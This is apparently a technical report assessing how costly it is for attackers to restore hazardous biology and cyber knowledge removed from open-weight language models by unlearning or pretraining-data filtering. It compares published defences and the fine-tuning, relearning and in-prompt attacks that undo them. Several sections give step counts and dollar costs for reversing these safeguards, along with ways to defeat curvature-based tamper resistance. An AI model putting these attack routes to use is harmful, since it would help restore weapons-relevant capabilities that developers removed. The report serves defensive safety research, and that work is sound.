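Suppose that after 500 steps of attack the ordinarily unlearned model answers 80% of forget-domain questions correctly, the filtered model 50%, and the model treated with the new method 62%. Then

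robustness = (62 − 80) ÷ (50 − 80) = (−18) ÷ (−30) = 0.6

The new method has closed 60% of the gap between ordinary unlearning and filtering. That score doesn't measure recovery cost, which could be much less than 60% of the cost of teaching a never-trained model. For example, the filtered model might have needed all 500 steps to reach 50%, while the model treated with the new method passed 50% after 100 steps and then improved slowly to 62%. For a target of 50%, the never-trained ratio would then be 100 ÷ 500, or 0.2.

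The score also depends on how weak ordinary unlearning is. If that model had recovered to 90% instead of 80%, the new method's score would have risen to (62 − 90) ÷ (50 − 90), or 0.7, even with the same method and the same attack on it. If the attack continued until all three models reached the same accuracy, both brackets would be zero and the score would be undefined. Scores from papers with different baselines or attack lengths are therefore not comparable.

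Lee and colleagues plot this score against another ratio, the training steps their method takes divided by the steps needed to train a model on filtered data. This ratio measures how much training the developer needs to install the defence and does not include the attacker's recovery cost. A reader could easily mistake it for a scratch ratio because its denominator is a from-scratch training run.

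### Effective compute slowdown

Some of the largest numbers in the field come from a measure that involves no attack. Rathi and Radford ask how much compute an ordinary training run would need to be as bad at medicine as their filtered model. From this they calculate the effective compute slowdown:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model ÷ compute at which an unfiltered run reaches the same forget-domain loss

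The loss here is the model's error in predicting medical text. To find the denominator of the slowdown ratio, Rathi and Radford train unfiltered models of several sizes, plot their loss against compute on logarithmic scales, and read off the compute at which the line reaches the filtered model's loss. If a filtered model took 10²¹ operations to train, and an unfiltered run would match its medical loss after 10¹⁸, the slowdown is 1,000, and the developer has paid to train a large model that predicts medical text only as well as a very small unfiltered one.

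The slowdown is a good measure of how much a filter kept out, and it works on small models that would score near chance on any exam. It doesn't measure how much training an attacker would need, because it compares two pretraining runs, in which medical text makes up a small part of a huge mixture. An attacker starts from the finished model, with all its general knowledge, and trains it on medical text alone. Rathi and Radford measured the attacker's fine-tuning separately. Their largest model had a slowdown of about 7,000, but to catch up it needed only 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as a model unlearned with RMU.

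The two measures can move in opposite directions. As Rathi and Radford's models grew, the slowdown increased, while the share of pretraining compute needed for the attack fell. The attack results support only the claim that filtering holds up better than unlearning as models grow, but a funder who saw just the slowdown would conclude that filtering becomes much more secure with scale.

### The attacker's cheapest other route

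Both ratios assume that the attacker insists on using this particular model. A real attacker wants the knowledge and will get it wherever it is cheapest:

attacker's cost = the lower of (recovery cost, cost of the cheapest other route)

Suppose an attacker could fine-tune the refusals out of an ordinary open model for $200, and removing its weapons knowledge raises the cost of getting that knowledge from the model to $50,000. If a rival open model of equal ability offers the same knowledge for $300, the removal makes the attacker pay $100 more. If the next cheapest route costs $1 million, the attacker pays $49,800 more, even though the defence and both of its ratios are the same.

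Attackers can often get the removed knowledge from published literature. An attacker who fine-tunes a model on forget-domain papers has to find the papers first, and could then read them or put them in the prompt instead. Rathi and Radford point out that document filtering fails when the missing text is supplied in the prompt. Removal therefore offers little protection for knowledge that a competent reader could get from a few known papers. It offers more when the model would otherwise combine thousands of sources or supply practical know-how that nobody wrote down in one place.

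OpenAI's study by Wallace and colleagues shows how a developer can make this comparison with other open models. Before the company released gpt-oss-120b, they tried to make it as dangerous as they could. They trained it to stop refusing requests, then used OpenAI's reinforcement learning methods, which reward a model for good answers, to train it on biology tasks with a web browser and on hacking exercises. They compared the result with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its threshold for high risk.

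On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but usually not by much. It matched Kimi K2 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, slightly beat DeepSeek on finding errors in published protocols, and clearly beat all its open rivals only on a new set of troubleshooting questions. On most tests, some other open model scored about as well as the version OpenAI planned to release, without browsing, or better. The extra training in cybersecurity made little difference. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release would add a small amount of biological risk, and OpenAI released the model.

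The comparison was somewhat unfair to gpt-oss, because the team did not fine-tune the rival models in the same way. With equal effort, those models would probably have scored higher, and the added risk would have looked smaller. The comparison also measured capabilities, whereas a funder would want to know how much an attacker would pay to bring each model to the same score. Nobody estimated that cost for gpt-oss, but it was probably not very different between models, since the rivals started at about the same level.

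The study also includes a small test of removal. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the model's pretraining data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. It did not do this halving for o4-mini, which is about as capable in general, yet the two models performed about equally well on biology. The partial filter apparently removed little knowledge, so an attacker had little to recover. Even a perfect filter would have achieved little at the time, because an attacker could have downloaded DeepSeek or Kimi instead.

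Every developer can use this argument to skip removal by pointing to the others' models. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that successive releases could each add a little risk and together reach a dangerous level. The problem is worse for a funder, because research on removal takes years and its results would be available to every developer. The relevant alternatives are therefore both what an attacker can download today and what they could get if most developers of leading open models adopted the method. Models already released would remain available but become outdated, so an attacker would have to choose between an old model with the knowledge and a much more capable one without it.

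How much that choice would hurt depends on how quickly unprotected models catch up. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the best closed model led the best open one by 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. If even one capable developer declines to remove the knowledge, the others may gain only months by removing it.

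### Falling AI prices

The cheapest other route also gets cheaper even when nothing new is released in the forget domain. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) calculates the lowest price at which any AI model could reach a given benchmark score. That price has fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, scoring 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

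The price of a given level of performance falls about 75-fold a year when that level is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Estimates also vary widely between tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

Suppose that bringing back the removed knowledge costs $5,000, and that the best alternative is to pay for a general AI model to find and combine the same material from published sources, at a cost of $100,000. The alternative is 20 times as expensive, so the removal sets the attacker's cost for now. The time until the alternative becomes cheaper is

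years = log(20) ÷ log(yearly fall in price)

If the alternative's price falls 13-fold a year, it takes about 14 months to match the recovery cost. At 75-fold it takes 8 months, and at 4.7-fold about 23 months. Raising the recovery cost to $50,000 would shorten all of these times, because the alternative would start at only twice that price. At 13-fold, it would match the recovery cost in about three months. The attacker would still pay more until then, but nearly all the benefit of the stronger defence would come early.

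This calculation holds the recovery cost fixed, but that cost would also fall, because computing gets cheaper and AI models can do some of the work of collecting data and running the attack. By Roodman and Bye's comparison, the price of AI performance has fallen about six times as fast as the price of computing. A recovery that is mostly compute would therefore become more expensive relative to a route that relies on running better models. Their figures are prices for running models and don't directly measure the cost of training one. They also exclude laboratory work, materials and the expert who has to check the answers. Where those make up most of the $100,000, the alternative will stay expensive for much longer.

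If better methods made it ten times cheaper to train an equally capable new model but did not speed up the attack, the scratch ratio of every existing defence would rise tenfold, even though no defence had improved. The never-trained ratio would change much less, because whatever makes it cheaper to teach a never-trained model will usually make it cheaper to attack an unlearned one. The never-trained ratio is therefore more useful for comparing removal methods from different years, while funders have to estimate the cost of other routes again each time they make a decision.

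## The cost of reversing removal done after training

Unlearning changes a finished model, so it costs a developer far less than training a new one. It also takes little training to reverse. In a comparison of nine unlearning methods on the same model, an attacker needed between 20 and 66 training steps, depending on the method, to reach a fixed score on WMDP's biology questions. The attacker needed 10 steps with the original model, before unlearning. Several defences published in 2026 resist reversal better, though mostly in tests against small attacks.

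### How the main methods work

Ordinary training raises the probability that a model gives to its training text. Gradient ascent does the opposite with text from the forget domain. It minimises

forget loss = average log-probability of the forget text

This loss has no lower bound, so a long training run keeps changing the model after it has stopped producing the text, which damages many of its other abilities. Developers therefore often add ordinary training on the retain domain, a combination called gradient difference.

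Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push as it takes effect. By the derivation in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, it multiplies each gradient-ascent update by

weight = 2r^β ÷ (1 + r^β)

where r is the text's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning, and the constant β sets how quickly the push fades. At the start, r is 1 and so is the weight. With β = 1, a passage at a twentieth of its original probability has a weight of 2 × 0.05 ÷ 1.05, or about 0.1, and the method mostly leaves it alone.

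RMU works on the model's internal activations instead of its output. For each token of forget text, it minimises

forget loss = squared distance between h and c × u

Here h is the list of activations at a chosen layer, u is a random direction the developer picks in advance, and c sets its length. If this succeeds, the later layers receive much the same meaningless signal for all hazardous text.

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model against simulated attackers. During training, the developer repeatedly runs a short fine-tuning attack, checks how much forget-domain ability it restores, and adjusts the weights so that a similar attack would restore less. This is a form of meta-learning, which here aims to control how a model will respond to later training.

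### Why the knowledge can stay in the weights

Gradient ascent makes each word of the forget text less likely, but it can leave the links between words and facts in place. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* with lists of first names. They trained a language model to memorise lists containing the pair "Anthony Mark", then applied unlearning until the model never produced the pair. Further training on fragments that ended at "Anthony", without "Mark", could bring the pair back. When the pair had appeared seven times in the original lists, the model completed it in all 100 test prompts after 17 steps. The completion rate was 97% for five appearances, 23% for three and zero for one.

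A weapons-related fact may therefore be easier to revive if it connects to much of ordinary biology than if it is isolated. However, the name lists are a toy example, and nobody knows how many "appearances" a real laboratory technique corresponds to.

Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view of gradient ascent in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of work up to mid-2026. They argue that it sends the weights along a new path rather than back along the path of the original training, and leaves the model's internal representations largely intact. They also find that none of the method families they review matches a model never trained on the targeted knowledge, and they consider anything short of that inadequate for hazardous knowledge. Like the privacy standard, this standard is stricter than a funder needs.

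RMU has a different weakness. It corrupts the signal at one point in the network, so knowledge stored in other layers can survive, and an attacker may only have to repair the signal. The evidence on RMU is mixed. Hu and colleagues easily restored an RMU model's multiple-choice answers but could not get it to complete sentences about the same material. Either some of the knowledge was gone, or RMU had damaged the model's ability to write about it, which multiple-choice questions would not reveal.

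With TAR, the developer rewards the model for defeating simulated attacks. The model can defeat them without losing the knowledge if its weights slow those particular attacks. An attack the developer did not simulate may then work at close to normal speed.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* offers a more general explanation, based on the geometry of activations. When a model processes text from one domain, its activations vary mostly along a few directions, which statisticians call the principal components. These dominant directions carry patterns that most of the text shares. Unlearning changes the activations mainly along them, and relearning on similar text quickly changes them back. The paper derives an approximate rule for how much of the change along one direction an attack reverses:

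share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σ² × T)

where σ² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of attack steps and c is a constant. Suppose c × σ² × T is 3 for a dominant direction. The attack has then reversed 95% of the change there. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same attack has reversed only 3%. The derivation treats the network as roughly linear, so the exact numbers mean little, but the team measured recovery above 90% along many dominant directions and much less along minor ones.

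Unlearning is not always reversible. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) sorted outcomes by whether brief retraining restored the lost performance and whether the model also lost knowledge it was meant to keep. A single round of unlearning usually did modest damage that was easy to reverse. On a 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the forgotten text fell from 78.9% to between 58% and 78%, depending on the method and its strength. Retraining with one pass over that text often brought accuracy back to about 77%. After many successive rounds of unlearning, some models collapsed entirely, and retraining repaired only some of these. The loss seemed both permanent and confined to the forgotten text in just one case, where "permanent" means that it outlasted an attack using no more data than that text contained.

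### Relearning or learning again

When an attacker trains a model on the text it was meant to forget, a rise in its score shows that unlearning failed only if the training revived knowledge that was still in the weights. The training may instead have taught the material from scratch, as it would teach a model that had never seen it.

Hu and colleagues tried to tell them apart with WMDP. They fine-tuned unlearned models on general background from public sources that answered none of the test questions, then asked 70 questions without the answer options. Another language model graded the replies from 1 to 10. One 7-billion-parameter model scored 5.92 before unlearning and between 1 and 1.67 after it, depending on which of three methods they used. After fine-tuning on the harmless background text, it scored between 5.08 and 5.2. The grades mainly reflected how relevant a reply was to the question,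 so they are stronger evidence that the model would discuss the subject again than that its answers were right.

Background on a virus also overlaps with more dangerous facts about it, so the second explanation remains possible. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a cleaner test, which *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* describes and reuses. The tester divides the facts into two groups that share as little information as possible, makes the model unlearn both, then trains it on one group and tests it on the other. One of their datasets pairs twentieth-century events with their dates. One event's date reveals almost nothing about another's, so a model that had never known the dates would stay near chance on the second group. If training on some dates restores the rest, the rest must have come from the weights.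 Deeb and Roger found recovery rates above 88% for leading methods.

*Robust LLM Unlearning* reported similar results with WMDP. After gradient ascent, Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.1% on cybersecurity questions. Training it on some of the questions raised its score on the held-out ones to 57.0%, against 57.6% for the original model. In biology, the same attack raised the score from 29.0% to 69.0%, five points above the original's 64.0%. Because the attacked model outscored the original, the attack must have taught it something new as well, probably how to answer this kind of question. To measure that effect, a tester would have to run the same attack on a model never trained on the removed knowledge.

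These results lower the estimated cost of data as well as compute, because an attacker doesn't have to find the particular facts they want the model to supply. They can use related facts, which are usually easier to find.

### How many steps unlearning adds

Few papers test many methods with the same attack and also attack the original model. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* did both, using versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The team fine-tuned each model until it passed 60% on WMDP's biology questions or had trained for about 510 steps. They ran five attack settings, from gentle to aggressive, three times each. The table gives the average number of steps.

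| Model | Score before the attack | Steps to 60%, gentlest setting | Steps to 60%, other four settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48% | 93 | 10–30 |
| RMU | 26% | over 510 | 23–40 |
| NPO | 28% | over 510 | 40–66 |
| Gradient difference | 23% | over 510 | 50–223 |
| TAR | 29% | over 510 | 66–126 |
| Five other methods | 20–34% | 120 to over 510 | 20–73 |

At the gentlest setting, seven of the nine unlearned models were still below 60% when the attack ended. TAR had risen by less than two points, but at another setting it passed 60% in 66 steps. In the other four columns, 34 of the 36 averages were between 20 and 90 steps. The largest average, 223 steps for gradient difference, seems to come from one run that reached the limit and two that finished in about 80 steps.

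At the attacker's best setting for each model, the nine methods needed 20 to 66 steps and the original needed 10, so unlearning bought between 10 and 56 extra steps. (A model trained on filtered data took 126.)

This costs almost nothing. The fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 12 seconds of processor time per step on a model of similar size. If TAR's 66 steps were equally large, they would take 13 minutes on one rented H200 and cost about $1.50 at the November 2026 price, compared with roughly 20 cents for the original model. If they were ten times larger, TAR would still have added only about $13. Unlearning also adds little labour, because the attacker needs the same skills, and much the same dataset, to improve the original model.

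The 60% target is an odd choice for measuring recovery because the original model scored only 48%, so every model had to surpass the original's starting ability. The original gained the 12 points in ten steps, probably more from practice with the test than from learning new biology. An attacker satisfied with 48% would need no steps for the original and at most 66 for any other model. Unlearning would then look slightly more valuable because the full cost of the attack would count as added cost, but that cost would still be under two dollars on the same assumptions.

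### The defences of 2026

If relearning mostly restores the dominant directions, a developer could make the unlearning changes in other directions. *Robust LLM Unlearning* proposes minor component unlearning, which removes the average activation and the highest-variance directions from the activations before calculating the forget loss. The team tested it with Deeb and Roger's split by adding it to two existing techniques. The first scrambles the output of the blocks that researchers believe store facts. The second, CIR, filters common patterns out of each weight update.

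After the attack, accuracy on the biology questions returned to 58.8% with scrambling alone, 29.7% with CIR added, and 26.4%, barely above chance, with minor components as well. On the cybersecurity questions, the figures were 55.8%, 37.2% and 31.6%. The same attack completely reversed gradient ascent. Scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell by less than one point from the original model's 65.1%.

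Most of the improvement came from CIR, however. Without it, minor components lowered the biology score after the attack by only 1.3 points. In cybersecurity, another addition, which steers training toward flat regions of the loss, did better than minor components, at 28.5%. The test was also small. The attacker trained on about 115 biology questions or 162 cybersecurity questions, with up to 100 passes over them. The held-out biology set had about 29 questions, so one question is worth 3.4 points, roughly the entire gain from adding minor components to CIR. The evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size, because relearning also restored less in all six tests on two other models.

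The team tried an attack they considered stronger, in which the attacker has the original model and uses it as a guide. It recovered less than the ordinary attack, 28.7% compared with 31.6% in cybersecurity, so the result is weak evidence of what a better attack could do. Someone who had the original model would also have no reason to attack the unlearned one.

Chen and colleagues look at which weights unlearning changes. Fine-tuning can move a weight only if the training text activates the part of the network that feeds it. If the developer confines the changes to weights that forget-domain text uses and retain-domain text mostly doesn't, training on harmless text should leave them alone. Their score for this property, the forget-retain alignment gap, is

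gap = similarity of the changes to forget-critical weights − similarity of the changes to retain-critical weights

The predictor takes 25 seconds to calculate for a small model, while the shortest attack tested takes half an hour. Across 30 unlearned models, it predicted how much knowledge an attack would restore much better than the total distance the weights had moved did, with a rank correlation of −0.78 against −0.36. It could save researchers a lot of computing, as long as nobody treats it as a substitute for an actual attack.

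Chen and colleagues' defence sets forget-critical weights to zero. In the test on fictional authors, the mixed attack raised the 3-billion-parameter RMU model to 0.755 but the pruned model to only 0.147. A model that had never seen the authors reached 0.082. However, the pruned model's general usefulness before the attack was 0.499, compared with 0.658 for the model that had never seen the authors. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, pruning lowered a 14-billion-parameter model from 58.3% to 42.9%, still far above chance, and lowered its MMLU score by 12 points. The WMDP score did not recover after the attack, but the attacker made only one pass over retain-domain text, which is the attack the method should resist best. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their argument weakens once the attacker has forget-domain text, because training on it affects the weights they changed.

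Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, try to place the released model on a plateau, where the attacker's loss is nearly flat in every direction that training would try. For a small step of length ρ,

fall in the attacker's loss ≈ ρ × size of the gradient

so a small gradient means little progress per step. They also make the loss curve much more sharply in some directions than in others, which slows training further. On a 7-billion-parameter model that had unlearned WMDP's biology text with NPO, 60 relearning examples raised accuracy from 26% to 63%. With their method added, the same examples raised it to only 36%.

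Sixty examples is a tiny attack. One person could probably collect that many in an afternoon, and *Deep Ignorance* used 80,000. A separate experiment by Nguyen and colleagues suggests what would happen with more training. They fine-tuned a protected model to comply with harmful requests and measured how often it did:

| Passes over the attack data | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 3.4% |
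| 20 | 27.5% |
| 50 | 50.2% |
| 100 | 52.5% |

TAR reached 54.9% after 100 passes, when the new method's advantage had almost disappeared. This experiment tested willingness to help, not lost knowledge, and the two may return at different speeds. But Nguyen and colleagues themselves say the method slows harmful fine-tuning and does not prevent it. It would be surprising if protection that wore off within 50 passes in this experiment lasted indefinitely for removed knowledge.

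None of the 2026 papers both ran its attacks until the defence failed and reported the recovery cost, so their results give funders only lower bounds on that cost, and fairly low ones.

### Slowing all further training

A developer can also leave the knowledge where it is and make the weights hard to train for any purpose. How fast a model trains depends on the curvature of its loss. Where the loss bends sharply, a long step overshoots, so training has to take short ones. For an idealised, bowl-shaped loss, the best method that uses only slopes is guaranteed to bring the remaining error down to ε after

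steps ≥ √(2 × L × d² ÷ ε) − 1

where L is the maximum curvature and d is the distance from the starting weights to the solution. If a developer makes L 10,000 times larger, the guarantee requires about 100 times as many steps.

SpecDef, the method in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, increases L by scaling up a few weight matrices and compensating elsewhere so that the model's outputs stay the same. General test scores changed by about one point at most. When the defence was strong enough, every attempt to relearn biology through ordinary fine-tuning broke the model instead of restoring its biology score, in all five settings tested. The defence takes seconds to apply, but it also blocks harmless fine-tuning, and many people download open weights in order to fine-tune them.

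The same paper proves that this protection cannot be worth much against an informed attacker. Let M be the largest scale factor in the defended weights, and m the largest that normal training tolerates. An attacker who understands the defence can restore normal training with a model at most about k times as large, where

k = log M ÷ log m

Suppose m is 100. If the developer chooses M = 10⁶, the attacker needs a model about three times as large. If the developer chooses M = 10¹², the attacker needs one about six times as large. Making the defence a million times stronger therefore only doubles the size of the model the attacker needs. The paper also proves that, under standard assumptions about networks and data, a developer who wants to raise the curvature without limit has to do it through the weight matrices. The bound therefore covers a broad class of defences, including ones nobody has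 invented yet.

The attacker's overhead was somewhat higher than this simple formula predicts, because small leftover effects in many layers multiply. On a 360-million-parameter model with every layer defended, the attacker needed a model about 4, 6 and 10 times as large at three defense strengths, each ten times the previous one. At the highest strength, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the team had only enough computing power to test the bound with one defended layer, and it held there.

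Such a defence would still stop someone who didn't know how it worked, and it could keep well-meaning users from removing safeguards by accident. It is less reassuring against deliberate misuse, because one skilled person could undo it and publish the resulting weights for others to use.

The theorem does not apply to knowledge the model no longer has, because an attacker who restores normal training speed must still teach the model that knowledge. The bound only multiplies the cost of that teaching. A defence that makes reversal ten times as expensive raises a $1.50 cost to $15 and a $50,000 cost to $500,000, which many attackers could not pay.

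## The cost of teaching a model that never saw the material

If a removal method left no trace of the forget domain, an attacker would have to teach the model that material from scratch. Researchers can measure how much training this takes by filtering the material out of the pretraining data, training a model on the rest, and attacking it. In the main studies so far, filtered models needed from 1.5 to more than ten times as much training as unlearned models to reach a set level of performance in the forget domain. For one filtered model, the estimated price of the computing ranged from about $3 to more than $234, depending on how the researchers attacked it and scored the result.

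### A filter in two stages

*Deep Ignorance* needed a filter that could run over roughly 500 million documents without using too much compute. The first stage checks each document against a list of forbidden terms. To build the list, a language model went through 15,231 of the WMDP biology papers and picked out scientific terms that rarely occur in ordinary text, and 6,178 terms remained after further checks. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training data.

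The second stage is a classifier, a small model that sorts the remaining documents into hazardous and harmless. The team trained it on 198,184 examples. Most of the labelled examples were scientific papers, but the same facts also appear online in lectures, news articles and exam questions, so the team had a language model rewrite papers in those forms. The classifier gives each document a probability of being hazardous, and the team discarded any document that scored above about 1%.

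In a test on papers and web pages, the term list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The classifier is meant to identify the harmless ones so they aren't removed.

Building and running both stages took 0.83% as many operations as training the model. About half of those operations went on generating examples for the classifier, which a developer would need to do only once. The filter's share looks larger in processor time. It ran for about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or roughly 2,900 GPU-hours, which is 18% of the time training took. The search for forbidden terms runs on ordinary processors, so the H100s may have been idle for much of that period.

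The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers. The strong filter skips the classifier and discards every document that the term list flags. The weak filter does the same in the first phase but uses the classifier in the second. The team kept the total number of tokens equal by training the filtered models twice on a small part of the remaining text.

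| | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents removed, first phase | 0% | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Documents removed, second phase | 0% | 4.96% | 9.36% |
| WMDP biology, multiple choice without the easily guessed questions | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| WMDP biology, fill-in scoring | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |

With fill-in scoring, both filtered models score close to the 25% expected from guessing, but their multiple-choice scores are nine or ten points above it. Some of that margin may come from knowledge of ordinary biology that the filter was never meant to remove, and some from clues in the answer options.

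The general scores hardly change, but they measure little of what a virologist would lose. The team's test of harmless biology leaves out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap with WMDP. The forbidden terms include "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly", so the strong filter probably removed much ordinary medicine. The team also trained a model with a much more lenient classifier, which discarded only 0.94% of documents in the first phase and 2.02% in the second. It released that model but left it out of the attack tests, so it is still unknown how little a filter can remove and still work.

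### Ten thousand steps of training

For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, because earlier tests had ranked it the unlearning method most resistant to tampering. Circuit breaking trains small add-ons to rotate the model's activations on hazardous text to right angles with their usual direction, and to keep its activations on other text unchanged. A second version adds latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activations to draw out the hazardous knowledge and trains the model not to produce it even then.

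The filtered models still resisted the attack after 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of WMDP papers, and the team estimates that filtering's advantage over circuit breaking is more than tenfold. Teaching a filtered model the material this way would therefore cost more than the roughly $234 of rented computing used in the attack, and the attacker would also have to pay to collect the papers.

*Deep Ignorance* may have overstated filtering's advantage by comparing it with circuit breaking rather than TAR, which it left out because TAR is expensive to apply and damages a model's fluency. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* tested attacks on publicly available unlearned models and found that one trained with circuit breaking lasted 23 steps at the attacker's best setting, while one trained with TAR lasted 66. If the same proportion held in the *Deep Ignorance* tests,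 replacing circuit breaking with TAR would cut filtering's advantage from tenfold to three- or fourfold.

The team repeated the fine-tuning with Wikipedia articles in place of the biology papers, which gives cleaner evidence that filtering and unlearning differ in kind. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores did not change. Wikipedia articles on other subjects can't teach a model about dangerous viruses, so the circuit-broken model must still have had the knowledge. If the filtered models had it too, this training did not bring it out.

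Training on the error-filled biology texts mentioned earlier was meant to protect a model better than just leaving the material out. It slightly slowed relearning as measured by multiple-choice questions, but didn't help against the other attacks.

### Supplying the material in the prompt

Filtering removes a model's knowledge of a subject but not its ability to understand a text about it. *Deep Ignorance* tested how much this matters with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that another AI model wrote from the abstracts of WMDP papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. The filtered models did well once the abstract was in the prompt.

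Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model mostly blocked this, because circuit breaking disrupts the processing of hazardous text wherever it comes from. But no defence in the study held when the team fine-tuned the model first and then supplied the abstract. This is likely because fine-tuning undoes the circuit breaking with little effort, and the abstract supplies the facts that the filter removed. The attacker therefore avoids the extensive training needed to teach the model the whole subject.

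A prompt can hold far more than one abstract. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot, accepts a million tokens at once, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). In the *Deep Ignorance* attack, the 24,453 WMDP papers average about 6,200 tokens each, so about 160 of them would fit into a single prompt.

The experiment is weaker evidence about harder tasks. Its questions were easy for anyone with the abstract, so it tested whether a model can look something up, and the team points out that a person could use the same search tool without the model. An attacker planning a long experiment needs the model to identify which papers matter, reconcile their methods, and supply practical details that none of them include. A filtered model might do this much worse than an unfiltered one given the same papers in its prompt. *Deep Ignorance* did not test for that gap,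 which would be a better measure of what filtering achieves.

The same weakness is useful when a company keeps the weights private. The company could serve a filtered model to everyone and connect it to a database of dual-use papers only for approved researchers.

### The same model after 126 steps

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* reports a far lower cost for the strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model. The model started at 40.8% on WMDP's biology questions and passed 60% after about 126 training steps, averaged over three runs. When the attack changed the weights less at each step, the model reached only 47.6% by the end of training, at 510 steps. An attacker would choose the faster setting, which would cost about $3 at the price per step used earlier for unlearned models.

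The unlearned models in the same study took 20 to 66 steps. Dividing by 126 gives never-trained ratios between 0.16 and 0.52. These ratios are rough because the unlearned models came from the Llama family, and a proper comparison would use the same model trained with and without the data.

The two attacks on the filtered model used very different material. *Deep Ignorance* trained it on scientific papers. The later study trained it on 1,020 of the WMDP questions with their answers, and tested it on 255 others. At six questions per step, the model had seen about 750 questions by step 126. If a question with its four options takes 100 tokens, that is 75,000 tokens, about 1/4,000 of what the *Deep Ignorance* attack used.

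The model is unlikely to have learned more biology from so little text than from 305 million tokens of papers, especially as those papers included the ones experts had used to write the test questions. The papers therefore contained many of the test answers, whereas the 1,020 training questions came with answers only to other questions. This suggests that the model learned a lot about the test from the training questions. It may also have learned some biology from them, since questions with answers present facts in a concentrated form, and the training and test questions come from the same six narrow topics.

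General exam practice would not be enough to explain the rise. *Deep Ignorance* tested this by fine-tuning a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice items from a general training set, after removing any that contained forbidden terms. Both models gained about two points on the harder WMDP questions, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points. But practice on other exams can't teach a model the habits of the people who wrote WMDP, such as making the correct answer the longest.

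Scoring matters here, because the later study used ordinary multiple choice, with no sign that it excluded the 405 questions that models can guess from the options alone. In the *Deep Ignorance* tests, the strongly filtered model answered 49% of those correctly, and 34.7% of the other 868. Suppose the attack taught the model to get every guessable question right and nothing else. Its score would be

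(405 × 100% + 868 × 34.7%) ÷ 1,273 ≈ 55%

Guessing could therefore account for about 15 of the 21 points the model gained. The remaining six are not firm evidence of new knowledge. A question counted as guessable only if three different models all guessed it, so the other 868 probably contain clues too. The attackers also stopped each run as soon as the score passed 60%, and luck typically moves a score by about three points on a test of 255 questions. The whole rise could, at a stretch, have come from guessing and luck, though this doesn't prove that the model learned no biology.

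The final score supports the same conclusion. The attacked model scored 61.8%, nine points above the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model, which scored 52.8% without any attack. The attacked model must have learned something from the training that the filter had not removed.

*Deep Ignorance* can also be criticized for using only one step size in its fine-tuning attacks, a value between the two in the later study. The later study's filtered model passed 60% quickly at one step size and never at the other, so trying more step sizes might also have made fine-tuning on papers a much stronger attack. The two teams' scores may not be comparable either. *Deep Ignorance* gives Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 72% on the full set of biology questions, while the later study lists a Llama-3.1-8B model at 48% before any attack, so either the model versions or the test procedures differ.

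To settle the matter, someone would have to run both attacks on the filtered model and its unfiltered twin, then score all four results with fill-in questions. The weight-rewriting experiments by Rosati, Carbo and colleagues come closest to this test. After the same training, the filtered model trailed its unfiltered twin by about 15 points, which looks like a real difference in knowledge. However, rewriting the filtered model's weights cut the gap to six points. For now, 126 steps is the best upper bound on the work needed to reach 60% on the ordinary test, and the work needed to restore the biology knowledge itself is still unknown.

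### Filtering words instead of documents

A news story about a hospital may contain two medical sentences and twenty about the hospital's budget. A filter that works on whole documents has to keep or discard the entire story. Rathi and Radford built a filter that works on single tokens and compared the two kinds on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed medicine while trying to keep biology, because models this small contain too little knowledge about weapons for a test to show any effect.

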